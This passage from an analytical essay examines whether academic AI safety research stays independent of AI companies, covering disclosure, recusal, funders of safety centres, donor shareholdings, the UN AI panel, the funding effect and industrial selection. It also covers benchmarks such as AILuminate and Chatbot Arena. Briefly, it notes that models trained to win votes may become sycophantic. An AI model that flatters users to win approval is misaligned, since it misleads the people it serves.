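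Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there. He described a healthy cycle in which academics learn from industry and bring that knowledge back to their students. He doubts it will continue, because someone used to a company's computing resources would find it hard to go back to a few poorly equipped graduate students.

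In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier explain why they turned down jobs at AI companies. They argue that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern the companies. They cite OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day its median researcher works. Company researchers also use models months ahead of anything the public can buy.

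The same facts are also a reason to join an AI company. If insiders know much more, a professor who stays at a university may fall behind and become a less useful critic. Chandar and Frazier's argument is therefore stronger for subjects such as law, economics and the effects of chatbots on users, where academics can learn a lot from outside the companies, than for research on unreleased models. Each departure also means the next one harms the public more, because the remaining experts have more claims to check.

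Universities are unlikely to outbid AI companies for researchers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues that they should not try, because very high salaries for a few stars would worsen inequality within science. It recommends supporting a broad range of researchers at every level instead. This would also help independence, since a regulator can more easily replace a critic who leaves when hundreds of people have the necessary skills.

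### Disclosure and recusal

The easiest remedy is to make researchers disclose their ties. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, has no mandatory conflict statement, although many of the same authors must provide one to journals. They suggest a short statement or a checkbox when authors submit a paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want authors without ties to say specifically how they are independent, for example that they have received no money from any social media company. Funders and editors could then find independent people more easily.

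A disclosure checkbox alone would achieve little. The journals in the social media study already required disclosure, yet most ties went unreported, and the researchers found no clear improvement over time. Universities could do better by publishing a register of their professors' work for AI companies, with dates, roles and approximate pay. Journals could check authors' statements against it, and companies could publish matching lists of their academic consultants.

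Even when a tie is honestly disclosed, readers have to guess how much it affected the result, and disclosure may make the adviser less careful. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Estimating coins is very different from writing a safety report, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

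Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, removes a person's influence rather than just disclosing it. It works best for separate decisions, such as reviewing a paper, buying a chatbot or promoting a colleague. It does little about industrial selection, because no single decision determines what a whole field studies.

Recusal also needs enough untied people to take over. If a share *t* of qualified experts have ties, an editor who wants *k* untied reviewers must find about

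*k* ÷ (1 − *t*)

qualified people. With the 30 percent rate among the named social media reviewers, three untied reviewers would require a pool of about four or five. If 80 percent had ties, the editor would need 15, which could be impossible for a narrow subject such as detecting deception inside a model.

A regulator short of experts without ties to AI companies could still question people with such ties about how a model works, as long as only people without them voted on whether the model was safe.

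Neither remedy does much about the hope of a later job, because there is nothing yet to disclose. A regulator could require anyone who judged a company's model to wait a year or two before working for that company. The rule would have delayed a move like Cuéllar's, but it might also deter the young researchers whom companies most want to hire and whose skills a regulator would need.

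## Who pays for academic safety centres

A professor with no ties to any AI company may still work in a centre that would close if one donor stopped paying. The fifth premise therefore applies to centres as well as people. A centre can depend on a company indirectly, through a donor who has a stake in that company.

Companies directly fund only a small part of academic AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses acknowledgements to trace the funding of papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10 percent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51 percent. The rest listed no funder. The company share rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

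These are minimum figures, because authors don't always name all their funders. They cover all AI research, not only safety, and they don't separate charities funded by technology billionaires from government agencies, a distinction that matters a great deal for safety centres.

### Six centres and their funders

The table lists some prominent grants to six centres. It leaves out many smaller grants and the salaries that universities pay.

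| Centre | Notable funding | Type of funder |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | $5.6 million (2016) and $11.4 million (2021) from Open Philanthropy | Philanthropy |
| Stanford HAI | Research grants paid for by Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee; company memberships | Philanthropy and companies |
| Mila, Montreal | A share of Canada's C$125 million AI strategy (2017); $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy (2017); C$4.5 million from Google (2016) | Government, philanthropy and companies |
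| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy (2018) | Philanthropy |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust (2015) | Philanthropy |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, to help launch it | Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded three of the six. It also gave $1.3 million in 2017 to support Percy Liang, who later founded Stanford HAI's centre for research on foundation models. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

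Its second grant to CHAI covered five years at about $2.3 million a year. That is long enough to support a doctoral student from start to finish, but CHAI would need to renew or replace the money around 2026. A centre in that position has a reason to keep its main donor happy, even if the donor never comments on its research.

A generous donor cannot guarantee a centre's survival. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, even though Open Philanthropy had provided much of the institute's money. The institute needed the philosophy faculty's permission to spend that money, and according to its final report, the faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising since 2020.

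Of the six centres, Cambridge's has the main funder with the least conflict of interest. The Leverhulme Trust's wealth comes from shares in Unilever, which makes soap and food, so the trust has little to gain if a particular AI model passes a safety test. Its grant was also meant to last ten years, longer than most academic grants.

### Public agencies

In 2023 NSF created Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme dedicated to AI safety. It offered up to $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn from data, and awarded $10.9 million in its first round. Proposals were due in May 2023 and January 2024. The programme was temporary, so academics who wanted NSF money for later safety projects had to compete in broader programmes.

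The grants combined public money with funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A professor who won one might reasonably have described herself as government-funded, although some of the money came from the same couple who supported CHAI.

Other agencies have funded narrower work. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, gave Carnegie Mellon $6 million for a centre on testing AI systems. This is close to what an independent evaluator would need, but the agency's priorities can change when the government does.

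Governments also hire academic centres to do specific jobs. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract with Mila to supply staff for the International AI Safety Report. The government did not open the contract to competition. Its first reason was that Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, chaired the report and needed researchers who answered to him. Officials assessed conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but did not publish the assessment.

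### Companies and mixed funds

Company funding often includes the company's own products. In 2025 OpenAI launched NextGenAI, which SiliconANGLE (2025) described as $50 million of funding, computing and credits for academics, with 15 research institutions as partners. Split equally, that would be about $3.3 million per institution, but part of it would be access to OpenAI's own models.

Some companies give academics grants to develop tests of AI systems. Anthropic's *Wellbeing research grants* announces $5 million in support for research on how AI affects its users, including funding, access to models and technical help. Recipients are to build open-source evaluations and work "fully independently". Publishing the tests is a real protection because critics can inspect them. But Anthropic still chooses who gets the money, and a test it helped fund could be used to evaluate its own products.

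Mixed funds combine money from several kinds of donor. According to Kahl, the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, had £27 million from government, industry and charities by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects. That averages £450,000 a project. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. A researcher supported by the fund receives some of OpenAI's money, but OpenAI cannot single her out for punishment by cancelling her grant.

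One of the 60 projects is at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Its grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months. Bengio leads the project and sits on the fund's advisory board. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but it did not answer a question about which interests the board's members had declared. Kahl points out that advisers can influence a fund earlier, by helping to set its priorities. The first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board, and it is unclear whether officials had consulted its members beforehand. Kahl presents this as a question for the government and does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing.

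A mixed fund can also lose its independence over time. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside researchers. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the fund until it closed in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over.

### Donors who own shares

Several investors in Anthropic's $124 million funding round of May 2021 also support academic safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and a charity called the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part.

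| Donor | Tie to an AI company | Academic recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, mainly through Coefficient Giving | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 | CHAI, Mila and the Oxford institute |
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the same investment round | Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he co-founded |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Invested in the same round | Carnegie Mellon's lab, through the Cooperative AI Foundation |
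| Reid Hoffman | Early donor to OpenAI, on its board until 2023 | Stanford HAI |

Open Philanthropy made all the grants listed earlier before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so his shares cannot explain them. The shares could matter when a centre applies for its next grant. Open Philanthropy also had an older tie to OpenAI, having given it $30 million in 2017 in an arrangement that put Open Philanthropy's director on OpenAI's board.

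Suppose a donor owns $500 million of shares in an AI company, and a harsh safety report would reduce their value by 1 percent. The donor would lose $5 million, more than twice what CHAI received each year from its 2021 grant. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so a fall in its value would reduce what he could give away without making him personally poorer. That removes much of his private motive to protect its value, but the charities that hope to receive the money would have an interest in Anthropic's success.

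It is also hard to predict how such a tie would affect what a donor wants. A donor with Anthropic shares might welcome harsh findings about OpenAI, or strict rules that Anthropic could satisfy more easily than its rivals. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, although he had invested in a company that would have had to pause its own training. An investment is still a reason to look more closely at a donor's influence.

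More money of this kind is coming. Portside's *How Tech Billionaires Are Disrupting Biomedical Science* (2026), a reprint of an October article in *Nature*, predicted that stock market flotations would make some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic extremely rich. Anthropic floated in November, and its employees could now become major donors to safety research. If most of them shared a view of which risks matter, projects that fitted it would get more money, even if the donors did not coordinate. But their views may vary, and some may fund their employer's critics.

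Nonprofit evaluators often draw on the same donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in an open letter. He found that many of them had grown with money from effective altruists, and that some people had roles at more than one. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. If a university centre and a nonprofit evaluator agree about a model, a regulator should therefore check whether they share a donor.

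Most of the six centres are independent in a narrow sense, because their largest known grants did not come from the companies whose models they might judge. Their claim to independence is much weaker if it also rules out donors with shares in those companies. By that standard, Cambridge's Leverhulme centre has a stronger claim than Carnegie Mellon's lab, and CHAI's claim depends on who has paid for it since its 2021 grant.

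### The United Nations panel

A dispute about the United Nations' scientific panel on AI shows how indirect ties can cast doubt on an official assessor. The UN's *Panel Members* lists 40 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

In July 2026, soon after the UN's scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left open how the panel defined, protected and demonstrated its independence. Without independence, they thought, the panel would be hard to distinguish from the many interest groups that already try to influence AI policy.

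In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

When Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, its donors included Tallinn, Schmidt's charity Schmidt Sciences, and Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Moskovitz. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt had all invested in Anthropic. Bengio has been one of the most prominent critics of how companies are developing AI, and these investments are not his own. Still, a reader of the panel's assessment of Anthropic would want to know about them.

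Kahl gives a more favourable account of the panel's procedures. The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, assessed their declarations of interests before nominating them, and agreed on safeguards such as recusal where necessary. This answers part of the criticism. But a check on a member's own fees and shares could miss a donor to her employer, unless the form also asks about the employer's funding.

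The AI panel also began with weaker rules than the UN's climate panel. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. A meeting of all member states sets the climate panel's procedures, including its conflict-of-interest policy. That arrangement gives politicians more control, so it protects better against influence from donors than from governments.

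Bak-Coleman and colleagues have proposed a body like the climate panel for research on information technology, partly to counter company influence. The UN dispute suggests that such a body would need to publish its members' declarations, its donors and the amounts they gave to guard against that influence itself.

### Universities as customers

Universities also pay AI companies. In Australia, UNSW Sydney is providing a version of ChatGPT to more than 80,000 students and staff (Smith, 2026, *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*). In Britain, the association of university leaders wants every undergraduate to have access to AI tools.

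A university is in a stronger position as a company's customer than as its grantee, because the company wants the university's money. The risk is that leaving later becomes difficult. Smith describes how staff build their work around one company's system, store knowledge in it and connect it to other university software. After several years, changing supplier means rebuilding much of the university's daily work.

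If a university's safety centre found that a chatbot the university had bought encouraged vulnerable students to depend on it, the finding would embarrass both the company and the administrators who chose the product. The administrators might not try to suppress the finding, but they would have reason to delay its publication or question the centre's methods. The centre would be better protected from this pressure if it reported to someone with no role in buying software.

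Universities could also use their position as customers to get better access to models. A contract for 80,000 users is valuable, so a university could ask for permission to test the product's safeguards, or for lasting access to old versions. Education ministers who met at UNESCO in September 2026 called for AI systems used in education to be open to audit. Smith recommends a system that lets a university switch between several companies' models, and UNSW is developing one. Such a system would also make it easier to drop a supplier that refused to allow research on its product.

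### The funding effect

The funding effect is the tendency of research to favour the interested party that paid for it. The best evidence for it comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. They drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research.

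Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that a product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on harmful effects was too uncertain to show a difference.

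On most standard measures of quality, the sponsored studies were about as good as the others, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A company can still get a flattering result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by measuring an outcome that the drug is likely to improve. Some of the difference in results may also be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising.

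Nobody has measured funders' effect on findings as carefully in AI safety research as in medicine. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 percent of those with other funders, but they did not measure whether the findings favoured the funder. The effect could be larger than in medicine, because drug researchers usually have to register a trial before it starts and AI researchers rarely do. It could also be smaller, because anyone can repeat a test on an open-weight model within days.

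Accurate studies can also mislead when taken together. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* recounts an argument by the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall that industries can fund honest research and benefit from its random errors. Suppose a chatbot harms some users, and a typical study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm. If a company funds 50 such studies, about ten will miss it by chance, and the company could publicise those ten unaltered. It could also pay for research on other causes of the same problem, such as loneliness or poor schools, until the chatbot seemed a minor concern.

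### Industrial selection

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) introduced the idea of industrial selection, in which a company supports researchers whose methods already suit it. This requires only that researchers use different methods, some of which tend to produce results the funder likes, and that the field reward productivity. The effect can outlast the grants, because researchers who publish more get better jobs and train more students, who learn the same methods.

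Their main historical example concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many doctors in the 1970s and 1980s believed that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death, and manufacturers supported researchers who judged drugs by how well they suppressed the beats. The drugs did this well, but a publicly funded trial later measured deaths instead. Of 755 patients who took one of two popular drugs, 63 died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo (3.5 percent). The earlier researchers could have been entirely honest and still have measured the wrong outcome.

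A variant of the earlier chatbot example shows how large this effect can become and how hard it is to reverse. In this version, ten research groups each run ten studies of whether AI agents cause harm. Five use skilled people to attack the agents, and find harm in 30 percent of their studies. The other five use fixed benchmarks, and find it in 10 percent. A company then funds only the benchmark groups, doubling their output.

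| | Studies using human attackers | Benchmark studies | Studies finding harm | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 15 + 5 = 20 | 20% |
| After the funding | 50 | 100 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 16.7% |

The overall rate falls by a sixth. To get the same fall by corrupting people, the company would have had to persuade researchers to hide one in six of their harmful findings, and somebody might have exposed it. If the company instead multiplied the benchmark groups' output by *m*, the rate would be

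(0.3 + 0.1*m*) ÷ (1 + *m*),

which gets closer and closer to 10 percent as *m* grows.

A careful reader can partly correct for this by looking at each method separately. The rates of 30 and 10 percent have not changed, so a review that reported them side by side would not be misleading. The correction stops working if the groups that use human attackers lose their students and close. Someone also has to notice that the choice of method matters, which took heart researchers years.

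Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the problem worse if the funders also reward past productivity. If a government paid for 60 more studies in the example and divided them according to each group's record, the benchmark groups would get 40 of them and the overall rate would stay at 16.7 percent. Splitting the studies equally between the two methods would raise the rate only to 17.6 percent. A public agency that wanted to counter the company's influence would have to favour the neglected method deliberately.

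Selection criteria that seem sensible can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange Request for Proposals* gives priority to researchers who have already published on the subject they propose to study. This lowers the risk of wasting money, but it also favours methods that are already common.

### Anthropic's $200 million fund

In June 2026 Anthropic promised $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). The money is mainly for economics and social policy, not for evaluating models. But it is among the largest offers companies have made to academics, so it is a useful test of how such funding might affect a field.

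Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists five priorities: how employers use AI, retraining, income support, ways for workers to share in AI's profits, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none below $1 million. At those sizes, $200 million would pay for about 7 to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own. Anthropic says it learned from an earlier programme that it could not easily manage many small grants.

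O'Connor, of the University of California, Irvine, is the fund's best-known academic critic. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), she asked what harm the offer would do to social sciences that she called "funding-starved". Her general concern is industrial selection, which she had already raised about technology companies' funding of academics (O'Connor 2025).

The agenda gives her argument some support. It is mostly about how society can adapt to AI, so a researcher who wanted to study whether companies should release some systems more slowly would find little relevant in it. The preference for large field experiments also favours a few well-connected research organisations. If several leading economists spent the next five years on such experiments, they would have less time for questions that Anthropic had not thought of or did not like. Anthropic accepts proposals outside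 its five priorities, but it says they are less likely to succeed.

There is also a good case for taking the money. A trial that gives people a basic income for several years costs millions of dollars, and the results could help governments whether or not Anthropic prospers. Most of the research would not test an Anthropic product, so the company has less reason to want a particular answer than a drug manufacturer paying for a trial of its own drug. The agenda even includes research on taxing AI companies' profits and the computing they use, which a company that only wanted good publicity might have left out.

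If academics refused such money, governments might not replace it, as NSF's cancelled grants suggest. An economist who turned down Anthropic's money might have to abandon her experiment. If she accepted it, she could protect her study by publishing her plan in advance, keeping the right to publish whatever she finds, and refusing to let the company see the results early. These steps would not help a researcher whose question was never on Anthropic's list, so O'Connor's criticism applies more to the field than to the person who takes a grant.

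Economists can therefore accept Anthropic's money for trials of income support with fairly little risk to their findings, but relying on the company to set a whole subject's priorities would be unwise. A centre that tests Claude would run a greater risk by depending on a grant of this size. O'Connor and Callender have also asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to industry (*Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*). Disclosure would help readers judge individual papers, but it would not show them which papers went unwritten for lack of money.

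### Pooled money at arm's length

The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, is a well-tested model for spending an industry's money on research into the harm that industry may cause. Since 1980 it has studied the health effects of air pollution, with about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines. A committee of scientists, rather than the sponsors, selects the research, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit the sponsors, and it does not recommend policies.

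The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. A Harvard study had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. Industry groups attacked the study and demanded the raw data, which included confidential health records. Harvard asked the institute, which carmakers helped fund, to organise an independent check. Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led a team that examined the original records and tried other statistical methods. Its results, published in 2000, were almost the same as Harvard's.

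A research institute for AI safety could take money from both governments and developers, and let scientists without ties to either choose the research. Suppose it had $100 million a year, half of it from companies in proportion to their revenue. A company with 40 percent of the industry's revenue would pay $20 million. If that company withdrew, the institute would lose a fifth of its budget but would not have to close. A university centre with one main donor would lose most of its funding if that donor withdrew.

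Pooling stops a company from rewarding a friendly professor or punishing a hostile one, and it reduces the danger that researchers will favour one company over its rivals. It works less well if all the companies want the institute to avoid the same subject, such as whether the industry should slow down. The public half of the money and the independent committees offer some protection against this. The committees would also need to support neglected methods on purpose. If they gave most of the money to whoever had published most, they could repeat the mistake that Holman and Bruner describe.

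Slowness would be a bigger problem than in pollution research. Krewski's team took about three years to check existing data, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. A pooled fund would therefore suit research on lasting questions, such as how people come to depend on chatbots, and support for centres whose staff could respond quickly. It would be too slow if every test of a new model needed its own grant.

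Carmakers also had a legal reason to cooperate. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act barred them from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed research that regulators would believe. AI companies have fewer obligations of this kind. Any of them could stop paying if it disliked a result, unless a law required it to contribute.

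## Whether university work becomes a safety standard

The sixth premise is that regulators and developers will adopt what universities produce. Developers already use academic benchmarks such as SWE-bench to show what their models can do. Adopting a safety standard is a bigger commitment, because its results can delay a release.

### From a paper to a rule

An academic test can work as a standard only if it is valid, meaning that better scores go with safer models. Somebody has to keep it up to date, and developers have to run it and publish the results. Developers that refuse or fail also have to face consequences, whether through the law, a contract or higher insurance premiums.

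| Step | What it takes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Evidence that the score tracks the danger | Researchers, often academics |
| Upkeep | New questions, secret test sets, permanent staff | Whoever pays the staff |
| Adoption | Running the test and reporting the result | Developers |
| Force | A cost for refusing or failing | Legislators, regulators, large customers and insurers |

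Academics have the most control over validity, but many of their tests are weak. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a safety benchmark has 500 questions and two models each pass about 90 percent of them. The standard error of the gap between their scores is roughly

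√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) = 1.9 percentage points,

so a two-point lead could easily be luck. A regulator who banned the lower-scoring model would have little reason to think it was the more dangerous one.

Maintaining a benchmark is harder for universities, because replacing old questions rarely leads to a new paper. Researchers at Princeton released SWE-bench in 2023, but OpenAI decided which version became standard and when to retire it. In 2024 the company paid software developers to check the problems and published a cleaned-up set of 500, which became the version that companies usually reported. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using that set because some of its tests were faulty and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

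A safety standard can gain force through private contracts as well as through law. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a start-up that certifies AI agents. The service combines an ordinary security audit with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. A bank could refuse to buy an agent without the certificate, and an insurer could charge more to cover an uncertified agent. Academics can influence such a scheme if its designers use their tests, but they have no vote on what it requires.

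### Grading companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford in 2023, has influenced companies more than most academic work on AI governance has. The researchers score each developer on how much it tells the public, using 100 indicators such as whether it discloses the computing power used to train its main model, what risks it tested for and how it enforces its rules for users.

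| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents, with a chance for companies to object | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

Every company that the researchers scored in both 2023 and 2024 disclosed new information in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other interventions, helped cause the improvement. That is plausible, since the researchers spent months discussing disclosures with company staff. But the researchers had also begun asking companies for reports, which would raise scores by itself, and there was no comparison group.

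*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had dropped almost back to where it started. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and from newly included companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024, by 2 to 37 points. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, no longer disclosed the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions it had reported a year earlier.

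All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a published ranking can lead the worst performers to improve a little without making any company open.

The index has had a more lasting effect through the law. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and for a bill introduced in the US Congress. A company can drop a voluntary disclosure at any time, but it could be fined for dropping one that the AI Act requires.

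A high score does not mean that a company's models are safe. A regulator can learn from IBM's score of 95 that the company publishes a lot, but a developer could score just as well by openly describing a dangerous model. The project also has career ties to industry, which are common in this field. Kevin Klyman, one of its leaders, took a job at Google in October 2025. His colleagues had finished the scores by then, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford independently reviewed his contributions.

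*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used public information and correspondence with developers to record each agent's components, uses and safety measures. It found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and records six categories of information about each, including legal terms, autonomy, evaluation and safety. For 25 of the 30, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests.

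The Agent Index doesn't rank companies, so none of them has a rank to defend, and it is harder to tell whether the index has changed what they do. It is most useful to people who already have some power over developers. For example, a hospital choosing between two agents could check which developer had published a safety test and ask the other why it had not.

### AILuminate and the industry consortium

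AILuminate is closer to a safety standard because it tests what models do. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium whose members include large technology companies and universities. Percy Liang of Stanford, Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology and Peter Mattson of Google led the MLCommons group when the work began in 2023. The group planned to build on Stanford's software for running evaluations.

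The benchmark's first full version, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child exploitation and suicide. Testers send a model 12,000 prompts that its developer has not seen, and other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The model gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". The lower four depend on how often it breaks the rules compared with a reference system built from open-weight models. An "excellent" grade requires violations in fewer than 0.1 percent of answers.

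That top grade allows fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 answers. If the judging models wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 1,000, they would add about 12 false violations, and even a perfect model would probably miss the grade. No model got an "excellent" in the first results. Academics could help by measuring how often the judging models are wrong, which needs only a sample of answers and careful human readers.

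In October 2025 MLCommons added a trial benchmark that measures how much worse models do when users try to get around their safeguards. The share of safe answers fell for most of the models tested.

AILuminate solves the problem of upkeep because a consortium can pay staff, keep the test prompts secret and replace old ones. The drawback is that developers help run it. Mattson's employer makes models that the benchmark grades, and a consortium that depends on company members would struggle to adopt a test most of them were sure to fail. Academics in the group can argue for a stricter threshold, but companies can still decline to publish their grades.

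### How Chatbot Arena left Berkeley

Students and professors at Berkeley, working with colleagues at other universities, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into ratings, using a formula in which model A beats model B with probability

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

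where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64 percent of the time.

Companies soon began quoting their Arena ratings when they launched models. In 2025 the project became a company, LMArena, and raised $100 million. One of its main investors was the investment office of the University of California, the university that had produced the ranking. The company also began selling evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

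*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of the site's comparisons and found that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The site also showed visitors some companies' models far more often, which gave those companies more data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30 percent.

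Choosing the best of many versions inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 such ratings will on average be about 20 points too high, enough to change the order of models with similar ratings. New votes after the release would gradually remove this error, but the company would already have received publicity for the inflated rating.

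LMArena disputed several of the figures and said that any developer could test unreleased models. Some of the critics were at Princeton, Stanford and other universities, but the lead researchers had an interest too, because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Even with fairer rules, the ranking would measure what people like. In the New York University experiments described earlier, people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them, so a developer who trained a model to win votes might make it more sycophantic. Chatbot Arena shows that university work can become the measure a whole industry watches, but it did so by ranking models by popularity and by leaving the university.

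### Professors who write public documents

Academics have more direct influence when governments ask them to write reports. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with 96 contributing experts, and the second in February 2026 with more than 100. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with different views accept it as a description of the evidence but also means that it doesn't require developers to do anything.

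The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. The European Commission appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting. Bengio chaired the group on reducing serious risks, and Bommasani, one of the people behind the Stanford index, was a vice-chair for the transparency chapter. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups could comment on the drafts. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers got special workshops with the chairs.

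Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show the Commission that it obeys the AI Act, and fines can reach 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Most leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

For the most advanced models, the code normally requires independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken the rule, and universities could help prevent one by training more people who qualify.

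This influence belongs to individual professors. The University of Montreal, where Bengio teaches, did not endorse the safety report's conclusions and cannot be held to them. Universities seldom take official positions on scientific questions, with good reason, since doing so would pressure staff who disagreed. But a professor can retire, change her mind or join a company, and a regulator who relied on her judgement would then have nobody at the university to ask. If the university itself ran a test, it could appoint a successor when a professor left, keep the records and answer for mistakes.

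Readers may also trust a result too much if they confuse a research group with its university. A company that advertises a good result from "Stanford researchers" benefits from the university's reputation, even if no one at Stanford outside the research group has checked the work.

### METR and the government institutes

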